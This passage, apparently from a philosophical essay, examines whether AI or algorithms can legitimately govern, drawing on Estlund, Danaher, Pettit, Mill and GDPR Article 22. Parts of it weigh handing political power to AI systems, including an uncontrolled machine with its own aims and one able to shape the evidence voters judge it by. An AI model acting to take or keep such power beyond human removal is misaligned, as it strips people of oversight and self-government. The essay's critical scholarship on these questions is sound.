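Defenders of epistocracy, rule by those most likely to make correct decisions, think that accuracy does help to answer the question. The philosopher David Estlund reconstructed their argument in order to reject it, and Danaher restates it in four steps:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by whether they reach the better ones.
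2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes those are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when power belongs to the few who know best.

The few need not be a permanent class, since a group can know best about one kind of decision for a short time. The argument therefore extends easily to a machine. If the language model is best at identifying which claimants cannot manage daily life, step 3 implies that it should decide their claims.

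Estlund accepts that some people know better, but rejects step 3. Someone can admit that you are right and still ask what makes you their boss. Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate it with a friend who spends on impulse and makes risky investments. You would manage your friend's money better, but that does not entitle you to take control of it.

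The example isn't quite like government, because your friend has a right to run her own finances, whereas nobody thinks claimants should rule on their own claims. Somebody else has to, and skill gives whoever appoints that decider an excellent reason to choose one candidate over another. If a passenger drives better than the bus driver, the bus company has a reason to hire him, but he may not take the wheel until it does. Officials get their authority by appointment, and a legislature could appoint a language model to the same job. So Estlund's point is a weak objection to using machines in the benefits office. It is a much stronger objection to putting a machine in charge of a whole country merely because it would govern well.

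### Whether everyone could accept it

Estlund thinks someone has the right to rule only if the justification for their power is acceptable to every qualified point of view. This excludes mad or vicious views but includes those of reasonable people who are mistaken. The requirement is a version of public reason, the idea that political power needs a justification nobody could reasonably reject. Estlund thinks epistocracy fails it because people can reasonably suspect that those who know most also have faults that outweigh their knowledge.

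In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan explains this "demographic objection" with two presidential candidates who seem alike, except that one has experience of international finance. The experience would be useful, but a voter might reasonably worry that people who have it tend not to care about social justice. Estlund himself aimed the objection at a mild form of epistocracy, John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund doesn't require the objector to have evidence of a hidden fault in educated people, or even to say what it is.

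A citizen could have the same suspicion about a machine. She might accept that a model knows more economics than any minister, but suspect that it picked up a slanted view of the poor from its training data. She can't accept that the machine will decide well, though her objection seems moral because it concerns the justification that people are owed. A long enough record of good decisions could make her doubts unreasonable, but she could still ask who gave the machine authority over her.

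Mulligan replies that Estlund's requirement also defeats democracy. He proposes that an objection to one form of government is sound only if at least one plausible form survives it. The usual reason to think that democracies decide well is that they have many voters. If each voter has a 52% chance of choosing correctly between two options, and they choose independently, a majority vote among about 2,650 people is more likely to be right than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But voters may share faults that outweigh this advantage. Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan's evidence that voters underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and studies suggesting that racism cost Barack Obama votes in 2008. If reasonable suspicion is enough to rule out government by the educated, it is enough to rule out democracy too.

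Estlund had tried to preempt this by treating democracy as the default. He argues that unequal voting needs an extra justification that equal voting doesn't, because it permanently and formally subjects some people to the rule of others. Mulligan answers that unelected agencies already rule people, and that anyone worried about coercion should treat having no government as the default. His first answer is weak, since voters can elect a legislature that abolishes an agency. The second is better, because a majority of 51% can coerce the other 49% as thoroughly as a committee of professors could. Equal voting does avoid inequality in who gets to coerce whom, but anyone who defends democracy on that basis is relying on equality as well as acceptability.

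Mulligan therefore seems right that acceptability alone doesn't favour democracy. But even if the acceptability objection to epistocracy fails, it doesn't follow that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule.

### How large a gap in competence?

Estlund's later work puts equality at the centre. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) says that each person in a democracy is still subject to the combined will of the others, but that this subjection is *symmetrical*, because nobody has legal power over anyone who lacks the same power over them. He then asks whether far better performance by a less equal arrangement could override a right to this symmetry.

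He compares this to paternalism. A stranger may not overrule your choices just because he would choose better. A parent may overrule a small child's choices because the parent is much more competent and the child falls below some threshold of competence. A very wise adult has no general right to overrule an ordinary one.

If government works the same way, progress in AI would not by itself justify taking power from voters, because a better machine leaves them as competent as they were. Anyone who wants to hand over government would have to show that voters are bad enough at their task, which is probably harder than showing that a machine is better. The case could still be made, because votes affect other people. An adult who wastes his own money harms mainly himself, whereas a foolish electorate can abolish the claimant's benefit. Estlund says only that democrats can't avoid this challenge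 by insisting that democracy has value apart from its results, not that they can't meet it.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher models his own argument on Estlund's, but it concerns whether people can understand and take part in the decisions that bind them:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
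3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's concern is opacity, which is different from the complaint that governments collect people's data in secret. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. The workers know this makes the warehouse more efficient, but the items are in no order a person could follow, so they need the software to plan their route.

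Citizens might likewise know that a tax system picks out the people most likely to evade tax without knowing how. Danaher thinks that isn't enough. If the state is to respect people as moral equals while coercing them, they must be able to scrutinise the factors that make the system work, though not every detail. He expects this to be difficult because companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine learning can produce results that programmers can't explain, and each program depends on many others.

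Premise 1 is demanding even for governments run by people, since few citizens could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher replies that our deference to experts may be a compromise that we should probably overcome if we could. If so, understanding is an ideal that governments meet to different degrees, and the language model might meet it better than an official who keeps his suspicions to himself. Premise 2 is more convincing for the scoring model.

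Danaher thinks a government that refused to use opaque systems would give up real benefits. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax agency find money for public services. They may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that the majority may dislike it for that reason. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build bias into software, but he thinks governments should take the possible gain in fairness into account.

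He then considers four ways to keep the systems and still let people take part:

- People could review the decisions. But they may be unable to follow them, and if only experts can, citizens have to trust the experts, which brings back epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's minds. But even the cleverest human couldn't follow a system that sorts through billions of items of data.
- Citizens could record officials, as officials already record them. Recordings would give them evidence, but wouldn't explain how an algorithm reached its answer.
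- Everyone could have an AI assistant. But most people would depend on others to build it, and might end up deferring to it. Danaher notes that top chess players could be poor partners for a computer because they second-guessed it too often.

Danaher concludes that review and enhancement together might work, but doubts that the enhancements will arrive in time. AI assistants arrived first, so the claimant can now show a chatbot the agency's letter and ask how to challenge it. This would make her a more effective participant even if she never understood the agency's model.

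How long the problem lasts depends on why people can't understand a system. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack access or the right tools, from incomprehensibility, where they couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk tool called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limits. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, and its workings were hidden only because its developer claimed them as a trade secret. A legislature could end this secrecy by requiring disclosure.

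Rost thinks a superintelligent governor would be incomprehensible, since it would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways that people could follow. This seems too strong, because it is often easier to check an answer than to find one. Someone who could not have designed a better tax system may still be able to see that a proposed one raises more money and leaves poor families better off. But checking requires results, and for some decisions these would come too late or depend on too many other things.

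### Whose duties does opacity breach?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what the public is owed. For example, a minister who hid her reasons might leave citizens unable to hold her to account. But algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards of legitimacy developed for human rulers apply to them with less force, and that critics of algocracy need a new basis for their objection.

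Volkov is right that it would be odd to accuse the scoring model of neglecting its duties, just as it would be odd to accuse a bridge of negligence. But when a bridge falls down, we can still blame the engineers. The agency owes the claimant an account of its decision whether it used an official, a model or a coin toss, so using an opaque model can put the agency in breach of that duty. Volkov's argument therefore matters most where no person or institution is responsible for the machine.

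Even if a machine has no duties, that doesn't make it legitimate. Legitimacy is a right to rule, and something can lack duties without having any rights. A landslide that blocks the road breaks no obligation to drivers, but they don't owe it obedience and may clear it away if they can.

### Consent, public reason and a vote

Stone and Mittelstadt say that the people who need authority are those who design, supply and use automated systems. An agency that already has the right to decide claims doesn't need new permission for everything it does. But automation can create new power. When courts used COMPAS, its developer gained influence over people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state, and nobody had authorised this.

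Consent is one way to authorise power, but it must be informed and voluntary. The claimant can't give informed consent to a model that nobody can explain to her, and she can't refuse it if the only agency that pays disability benefit uses it. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so consent would protect them least. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can work only where the stakes are low.

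They also doubt that public reason can settle the details. The philosopher John Rawls meant it mainly for constitutional basics, such as equal political rights, on which reasonable people can find common ground. Reasons that everyone accepts are much harder to find for a particular trade-off between two kinds of error. Reasonable citizens can disagree about how much worse it is to wrongly refuse a benefit than to wrongly pay one, and so about where to set the scoring model's threshold.

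Democratic authorisation can deal with this disagreement because it requires people to have equal influence over the answer, not to agree on it. Following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt say that voters should choose their representatives and the policies those representatives carry out, and be able to contest their decisions, but they don't expect voters to write software. A legislature licenses insurers and forbids them to discriminate, but leaves them to set each premium. Similarly, it could decide how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment and leave statisticians to work out the threshold.

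In real democracies, rich people usually have more influence than other voters. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect democracy can still authorise a system to some extent. That seems sensible, but if the claimant's country is too unequal to authorise a machine, its human officials' authority over her is also in doubt.

### Is rule by a machine subjection at all?

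Some people might say that a machine needs no right to rule because it doesn't rule anyone. In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes dependence on things from dependence on people. Being unable to cross a flooded river doesn't make someone less free in the sense that matters to Rousseau, but needing another person's permission to cross does. He thinks dependence on people corrupts both master and servant, and his remedy is law. He imagines that if no human power could break the laws, just as none can break the laws of nature, dependence on people would become dependence on things.

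Government by software could seem to fulfil this idea. Aneesh's bank teller cannot put an address in the phone number field, even if he or his supervisor wants to. If the claimant is refused because of the scoring model's output, she could not have changed the decision by being pleasant to an official.

But Rousseau expected the people to make the laws, and a machine's rules may come from a minister or a company. In *Emile*, the tutor lets the boy run up against physical obstacles instead of orders, but secretly arranges many of them, so that the boy feels free while the tutor controls him. A claimant who faces a threshold that a minister chose is in much the same position, and her complaint is then against the minister rather than the machine.

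Danaher considers a similar point, that the real threat comes from the elites who program the system. He replies that the programmers may eventually no longer understand such systems, and that rule by programmers would be no more legitimate than rule by the system. Whoever controls the system may also misuse it, but that is a practical risk.

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when it isn't misused. He defines domination as being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will and that you cannot check, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. He holds that only an agent can dominate, though the agent may be a group or an institution. Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that much of our political thinking rests instead on claims against inferiority, meaning claims against being set beneath other *people*.

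The two accounts agree about most machines, but they come apart when nobody controls a machine that has aims of its own.

| | A minister instructs the machine | Nobody can instruct a scoring model | Nobody can instruct a machine with its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an agent have unchecked power? (Pettit) | Yes, unless citizens can check her | No | Yes |
| Does one person stand above another? (Kolodny) | Yes, unless citizens have equal influence over her | No | No |

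Estlund's symmetry also seems to hold in the last column, because no citizen has a legal power over another that the other lacks. Rule by a machine that nobody controlled would then be more equal than rule by the educated. Someone who objects to such a machine must be objecting to something other than hierarchy among people.

In *Replies*, Kolodny calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" that includes a wish to be insulated from invasion. On this view, people fear an uncontrolled machine partly because it might hurt them. That worry is prudential, and a strong enough guarantee of safety would remove it. Pettit would say that people would still have a moral complaint even if the machine were perfectly kind.

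Pettit's view has some force here. People who depend on a master's goodwill learn to please him, whereas people who live under a volcano don't try to please it. If claimants had to guess which tone of voice worked best with the language model, and rehearsed it before they called, they would be acting like a master's dependants. The scoring model would not have this effect, because it uses only ten answers and a diagnosis. So the flexibility that makes the language model better at recognising exceptions also makes dependence on it more like dependence on a person.

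A machine can also preserve human hierarchy after the people at the top have gone. Suppose past officials paid villagers less readily than townspeople, and the scoring model learned this pattern from their decisions. Villagers would remain beneath townspeople even if nobody now wished it. Kolodny's *Replies* discusses a similar idea, Dorothea Gädeke's "systemic domination". Elena Icardi says this can involve an objectionable asymmetry of power without "an identifiable superior individual". Kolodny thinks Gädeke is really describing inferiority.

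If nobody controls the machine and it ranks nobody below anybody else, it is hard to say who wrongs the claimant. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) says that even a technically excellent system is illegitimate if those who exercise authority through it cannot justify it, answer for it or be corrected. But here nobody exercises authority through it. The claimant could blame the people who set up the machine and gave up control of it, since they imposed their choice on everyone who came later. She could also blame anyone who can switch it off and doesn't. If the people who set it up are all dead and nobody can switch it off, she may have no one to blame, which is a good reason not to build it.

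### Voting a machine in, and out

The people might instead put the machine in charge themselves. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues that algorithms should assist political decision-makers rather than replace them, because in a democracy the final decision belongs to the people. This argument needs a further premise, since the people might use their final decision to replace the decision-makers with algorithms. Estlund mentions the old puzzle of whether democracy is still required if voters would decide against it.

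In the chapter of *The Social Contract* titled "That Sovereignty Is Inalienable", Rousseau argues that a people can lend someone power but cannot hand over its will, and that if it simply promises to obey, it stops being a people. A permanent handover also has a more ordinary problem. Sixty years after a vote to hand over power permanently, nearly everyone under 78 would have been too young to vote or not yet born. If equal influence is what authorises power, a vote that leaves them no influence can't authorise power over them.

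A permanent handover to algorithms would take decisions away from later voters, so it is more like abolishing elections than entrenching a constitutional right. Its defenders can reply that democracies already bind later voters. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few people think this makes it illegitimate. But the German rule leaves most decisions to later voters and protects their power to make them.

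So a people can probably vote a machine into power legitimately, but only if later voters can remove it. Rost considers a superintelligent authority with a limited task. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve this authority, and would have to reauthorise it periodically. Reauthorisation is a stronger safeguard than a right to object, because the machine's authority ends unless voters renew it. Ancient Rome similarly limited its emergency dictators to six months.

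Rost still thinks such a vote could become a formality. Legislators can judge a central bank because they can see whether inflation is on target, and they can replace the people who run it. Voters might have no independent way to judge a machine that understood the economy far better than they did and could shape the figures they relied on. Each success would also give them a reason to extend its powers, and every extension could be democratic. After several renewals, voters might still have the right to dismiss the machine but no longer know how to use that right.

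In the benefits office, this problem is manageable. A legislature could authorise the language model for five years, have a panel of people re-examine a sample of its decisions, and let its authority lapse if the results were poor. If the claimant then asked who gave the machine the right to decide, she could be given the same answer as for an official. That answer would be much harder to give if the machine also ran the panel, drafted the laws and counted the votes.

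## The value of a people deciding for itself

Even if a perfect machine wronged nobody, a country that let it govern might lose something good. There may be value in people running their own affairs, mistakes included.

John Stuart Mill is the best-known defender of this idea. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he imagines "automatons in human form" that build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange the men and women of his day for them. His example differs from automating the courts, because the automatons replace people altogether, whereas a country with robot judges would still have people in it.

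Mill holds that people exercise judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who let others plan his life might end up on a good path, but Mill asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

### The good despot

That chapter is about how individuals live. Mill makes a similar argument about countries in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he attacks the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best government if only one could be sure of a good despot. He doubts that any king could supervise a whole country in the twenty-four hours a day he shares with the humblest labourer. A machine that ran in a million copies would get round this, but Mill is willing to drop the point anyway. He grants the despot good laws, fair taxes and honest courts, and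 still objects:

1. Few people think hard about a question when their thoughts can have no effect.
2. Under an absolute ruler, what the public thinks about common affairs has no effect.
3. So most people will stop thinking about common affairs, and then stop caring about them.
4. A people in that state is stunted, and has little spirit left to resist a worse ruler.

Mill's example of the last step is Augustus, a mild despot who he says prepared the Romans for Tiberius, a cruel one. He even thinks that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because the good one does more to weaken people's minds and energies.

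The despot could allow a free press and local councils, and Mill agrees that this would remove many of the evils of despotism. But sooner or later public opinion would turn against some policy. The despot would then have to give way, and so become a constitutional king, or else suppress the opposition or live with permanent conflict. A machine whose moral views most people reject, which is the kind that advocates of government by machine hope for, would face this choice early.

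### Does taking part improve people?

All four steps describe effects on people's characters, so this is a prudential ground. It would no longer hold if a machine could govern while leaving people as thoughtful and public-spirited as before. Mill himself treats it as conditional. His *Individual Freedom*, reprinted from the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, calls despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims to improve them and succeeds. Mill worked for decades for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Someone could make the same excuse for letting a sufficiently clever machine rule us.

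Mill's evidence is mixed. He credits the popular courts and assembly of Athens with raising ordinary citizens above any other mass of people, and thinks that jury service and parish offices had a smaller effect of the same kind on the English lower middle class. A juror has to weigh interests that aren't his own, usually beside people with more practice at it. But much of the rest is national stereotype, such as his contrast between the English, who say "What a shame" when something goes wrong, and the French, who recommend patience.

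Modern researchers have tested a narrower claim, that voting changes voters. One method compares people on either side of a cutoff, such as those who turned 18 just before or just after an election. Holbein and Rangel (2020), in *Does voting have upstream and downstream consequences?*, looked for effects on young people's political interest, knowledge, social awareness and group membership. Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Voting Transformative?*, added a large American survey and a meta-analysis of earlier studies, but neither paper gives Mill much support.

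An experiment by Victoria Shineman was more promising. *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* reports that people who were intensively encouraged to vote ended up knowing significantly more about the campaign. But learning about a campaign falls short of learning to weigh other people's interests, and the encouragement may have mattered more than the voting.

Mass elections may even teach bad habits. *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* (2026) argues that voters have an obligation to know, or at least have good reason to believe, that their choice serves the common good as well as any alternative. In a village of 250 people, villagers voting on how to share water learn most of what they need from daily life. In a country of millions, learning enough takes a lot of work and brings the voter almost no personal benefit, so elections reward carelessness. A third of American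 voters in a 2022 survey could not identify their senator and their representative in the House, and in 2018 only 19% knew who their state senator was.

The same paper's model of a responsible thinker is the juror in *12 Angry Men* who makes the others go back through the evidence, which fits Mill's remarks about juries. If the aim is to improve people's characters, spending a week re-examining the language model's decisions on disability claims would probably do more for twelve citizens than a general election does. But only those twelve would benefit, so a country would need a great many panels.

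### Doing it ourselves

Suppose a machine governs well and also runs excellent mock parliaments. Everybody takes a turn, argues about real laws and hears from the people those laws affect. Citizens become as wise and public-spirited as Mill could wish, but none of their votes counts. If something is still missing, it must be the value of actually deciding, since the mock parliaments already provide the benefits to character. That value would be a moral ground for preferring people.

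Some activities plainly have this sort of worth. A man who hires a professional to write his speech for his sister's wedding may get a better speech, but his sister wanted one he wrote himself. If she needs an operation, she'll want the best surgeon and won't care whether her brother takes part. Government seems to include both kinds of activity. Deciding how much a country will do for people who can't manage daily life is a little like writing the speech, while adding up a claimant's payments correctly is more like performing the operation.

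Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, makes an argument of this kind about whole peoples. He thinks the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to an AI that is more likely to be right than any humans, alone or together. For instance, the suspicion that educated rulers will favour their own class seems to lose much of its force when the ruler belongs to no class. Donahue offers a different objection, which seems to need steps like these:

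1. It is valuable for a people, and not just for the individuals in it, to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement.
2. An achievement belongs to a people only if the people decided on it.
3. Under every form of epistocracy, someone or something else makes the important decisions.
4. So epistocracy does not give a people an adequate opportunity to build such a record, however good its decisions are.

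Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its colonies in 1833 may be an example. Hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions for it, and the British have been proud of it since. If a machine had governed Britain and ended slavery in 1733, the British couldn't have taken pride in ending it themselves. They could still have done good through voluntary work, such as giving money to relieve famines abroad, but this would have been an incomplete substitute because a charity can't outlaw slavery.

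The example also raises problems for the argument. The enslaved would surely have chosen 1733. Parliament paid their owners £20 million in compensation and gave the enslaved nothing, and few people in Britain could vote, so it's doubtful how far the people decided at all. A moral record also includes failures, and it's hard to see why a people should want the opportunity to build such a record if the failures are likely to outweigh the achievements. Donahue's argument requires the opportunity to be valuable in itself, much as we might think a grown-up son should make his own choices even if we aren't confident that he'll choose well.

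### Authorisation

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to autonomy. He starts from Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected politicians with legislatures chosen by lot, each with about 300 members and a single subject, such as farming. Guerrero thinks they would respond better to public opinion and make better law. Slater points out that if these were all that mattered, an AI that did better on both should replace these legislatures too.

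He calls this AI Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. It learns what people want from surveys and social media and writes laws that everyone agrees are better than the politicians' own. Politicians start copying its proposals and become expensive intermediaries. One of them then ignores its advice, with bad results, and the angry public votes to let Landru decide everything.

Slater thinks this society lacks authorisation. An assistant who orders new office furniture without asking wrongs his employer, even if she would have asked for the same furniture the next day. If she has told him to make such decisions himself, he doesn't wrong her, but she may still feel that her part in them is missing. Slater explains this with the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, according to which people must decide for themselves what is valuable and be responsible for the shape of their lives.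 He thinks something similar holds for groups.

The public would have to vote regularly on Landru's proposals. Autonomy is a feature of a whole life, or a whole history, so one vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru wouldn't be enough. Landru would also have to explain its proposals in terms that at least some people could follow and pass on, because people can't be responsible for a law if they know nothing about what it does or why. If both conditions were met, Slater would have no objection to Landru writing the proposals.

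The example of the assistant makes the case look easier than it is, because the employer owns the office. A disability benefit law mostly affects people other than those who vote on it, and no voter owns the claimant's income. Slater's argument may show that a people loses something when Landru decides, but it's less clear that the people was entitled to everything it lost.

### When a people wrongs a minority

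Suppose voters in the claimant's country decide that disability benefit should go only to people whose condition shows up on a medical test. Her exhaustion doesn't show up on one, so she and 30,000 others each lose £4,000 a year. A machine would have correctly identified this as unjust and kept the benefit.

Mill's defence of individual liberty is little help here. He lets people act on their own opinions "at their own risk and peril", and allows society to restrain them when they harm others. A people is made up of many individuals, and some of them can make a mistake that harms the others, as the majority does here to the 30,000.

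A defender of self-government can point out that the claimant is one of the people. She could vote and argue against the change, and can try to reverse it at the next election. This reply has some force if she has a real chance of winning. It has much less if people like her lose every time, and none if they can't vote. A majority that silenced her or took away her vote couldn't appeal to self-government, since she would no longer be one of the people governing.

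Such mistakes are probably common. Bentham's Bulldog quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubts that any society except perhaps our own has avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and the torture of prisoners. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid such wrongs. A defender of self-government can answer that people ended many of these practices themselves, but the victims had to wait, sometimes for centuries.

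One compromise is to give the machine a veto, so that it could strike down laws that wrong a minority but couldn't make its own. Many democracies already give judges this power and still govern themselves, though the people can usually amend the constitution and new judges replace old ones. A veto would have saved the claimant's benefit, but it wouldn't help a minority that suffers because nobody thought of passing a law to protect it.

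### One vote among millions

One might also doubt whether an ordinary citizen governs anything. The claimant's neighbour has voted in every election for forty years, and each result would have been the same without her vote. She seems to lose very little if a machine takes over.

One person's vote may be worth more than it looks. Suppose that it has a one in four million chance of deciding an election, and that the better government would be worth £100 to each of 60 million people. If studying the candidates raises the voter's chance of picking the better one from 50% to 60%, studying them is worth about 0.00025 pence to her, but £150 to the country. So the argument that careful voting isn't worth the effort applies to selfish voters, but a voter who cares about other people has a good reason to study the candidates.

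That reason still concerns results, and by that standard a machine that always picked the better government would be worth far more. *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (Lovett and Zuehl, 2022) argues that citizens can be joint authors of their political affairs, without any of them being the sole author, when those affairs express intentions the citizens share. The neighbour herself would lose her part in that joint authorship. A singer in a choir of 200 could stop singing without anyone in the audience noticing, but she still helps perform the piece, unlike someone who stays at home and plays a better recording.

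Most choir members, however, know what they are singing. Lovett (2020) had argued that citizens may be too ignorant and too easily influenced for democracy to give them this kind of autonomy, because they often don't know what their political choices lead to. Slater's requirement that the public be informed raises the same difficulty. If the neighbour has never heard of the ten-task regulation, it is hard to call her one of its authors. So today she might mainly lose the chance of a better democracy, though that chance could be worth a lot.

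### Choosing ends and leaving the means

People might keep most of what matters by choosing the aims of disability benefit and leaving a machine to draft the regulation and decide the claims. This could be acceptable on Slater's view, since he allows that in some contexts the public need only set a general direction. It also seems compatible with Donahue's argument, because a people that chose the aims could take credit for them, much as voters now take credit for a health service that others run.

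This value depends on the people actually choosing. Landru works out what they want from surveys and social media, but someone who tells a pollster that benefits should be more generous hasn't had to decide who will pay. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) considers AI agents that would stand in for citizens by representing their preferences. These agents might provide some of the benefits of mass participation with hardly any effort, but they would undermine the reasons for valuing participation itself. They could also prevent citizens from arguing with one another and changing their minds as a result, because each agent would report the view a person held before anyone had challenged it.

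Advice can also become binding in practice. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgement that people regard as superintelligent. It recommends using AI's account of the public's views to help people understand themselves, but never as a binding decision. That is sensible, but the politician who ignored Landru was legally free to do so, and public anger took that freedom away in practice. A people may need to reject good advice occasionally to keep the ability to reject advice at all.

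### Replies from an advocate of handing over

In the Bentham's Bulldog essay, Adelstein gives several replies to the worry that handing government over to algorithms would disenfranchise people. One is that most people already decide very little. Representatives make nearly all the decisions, children can't vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop.

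Children get the vote when they grow up, and representatives have to face the voters again. Voters don't choose cancer drugs, but they influence how much their country spends on them. Even a limited say in government is worth a lot to the people who have it, just as a father who sees his children only at weekends would still lose a great deal if he never saw them again.

Adelstein also finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses the moral complaint that rule by experts imposes values on people. If Adelstein is right, that complaint fails, and only prudential complaints remain, which a good enough machine would resolve.

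The fact that colonies wanted independence gives some support to the idea that self-government is good in itself, though less than it first seems to. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, is remembered for saying that he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. Many people admire that preference, and their admiration is hard to explain if only results matter. But Quezon reportedly added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own, which is a point about results. Colonial rule also set one people above another, which rule by an independent machine wouldn't do.

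Adelstein also suggests that people could keep unfettered control of the solar system as a protected domain, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe, which most people care little about and couldn't reach for a very long time. In doing so, Adelstein concedes nearly everything that the arguments above are meant to defend. A people running the solar system would have plenty of opportunities for moral achievement, and Adelstein accepts that it would also go on making serious moral mistakes there.

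It is unclear what would protect the domain. Mill says that people granted freedoms by a despot could never forget that they held them "on sufferance". Adelstein suggests that if disenfranchising people is wrong, morally superior AIs would realise this and leave the power with them. They might, but people would then govern themselves only with the AIs' permission, like the despot's subjects.

Adelstein's strongest reply starts from his expectation that almost all future beings will be digital minds. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human. If AIs would look after these minds better than people would, handing power to AIs might benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say. Adelstein thinks this would be right, just as it would be right to take away one person's vote to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

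A people can still govern itself when one person loses her vote, but not when everyone does. With numbers this large, that difference won't change the result. A defender does better to ask whether handing over power is the only way to get the benefit. If people can be persuaded to give up power for the sake of digital minds, they can probably be persuaded to pass laws protecting those minds, which is a smaller sacrifice. Adelstein doubts that people would pass such laws, but then his argument supports taking power from people who wouldn't agree to give it up. His argument also doesn't apply to most of what governments do, since who sets the rules for disability benefit, for example, doesn't affect what happens to galaxies.

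### How much injustice?

Most defenders of self-government would keep it even if it led to one wrongful refusal, but few would accept unlimited injustice for its sake. Between these extremes, it matters who is harmed by a bad decision. If a town votes for a swimming pool when a library would have served it better, the townspeople have spent their own money badly, and making the choice themselves may well be worth that loss.

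The new disability rule is different. It costs the 30,000 people £4,000 a year each, or £120 million in total. Shared among 40 million voters, that would be £3 each, which most of them might gladly pay to keep their say over the law. But the claimants bear the whole loss, and each gets in return the same small share in self-government as everyone else.

The voters could make this fairer by compensating the people they had wronged. But to do that they would have to know the rule was unjust, and then they could change it instead. So the injustice that self-government might excuse is mostly the kind people commit by honest mistake.

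Good advice from machines would make that excuse harder to use. Suppose that voters learn from a model with a long record of being right that the rule is unjust, with reasons they can follow, and that through it they meet some of the people who will lose their income. If they doubt the model's reasoning and say why, they are still governing themselves in a way that deserves respect. If they accept its conclusion but keep the rule because it saves them £3, the claimant has no reason to put up with the rule for the sake of the voters' moral record, because keeping it only makes that record worse.

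## The right to a human decision, and whether either ground secures it

The disability claimant may only want to insist that a person decide her claim, without wishing to govern her country. Some legal systems already let people do this, at least formally. A legal right is a harder test of the preference for people than a survey is, because it obliges an agency to provide a human decision-maker even when a machine would have done better. Anyone who defends such a right needs a ground that still holds as machines improve.

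### Article 22

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing someone a disability benefit surely does.

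An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require human intervention to be one of them. The GDPR's preamble recommends it but isn't binding.

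This makes the right weakest where the claimant needs it. She has no contract with the benefits agency, and a parliament can pass a law allowing a language model to decide disability claims.

The word "solely" leaves another gap, since an official who glances at "0.08" and signs the refusal has taken some part in the decision. European regulators have said that token involvement isn't enough. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. But many decisions remain outside the article, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the article's European predecessor remained a dead letter. The right to contest a decision is also vague. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026)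 repeats two legal scholars' complaint that the GDPR "barely articulated" it.

The article may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments at first seemed to drop the idea, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But a June draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), appears to keep one part, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

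The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that talks have to wait for the European Parliament, which should settle its own position in February. Article 22 stays as it is until the governments and Parliament agree.

### Appeal, opt-out and exclusion

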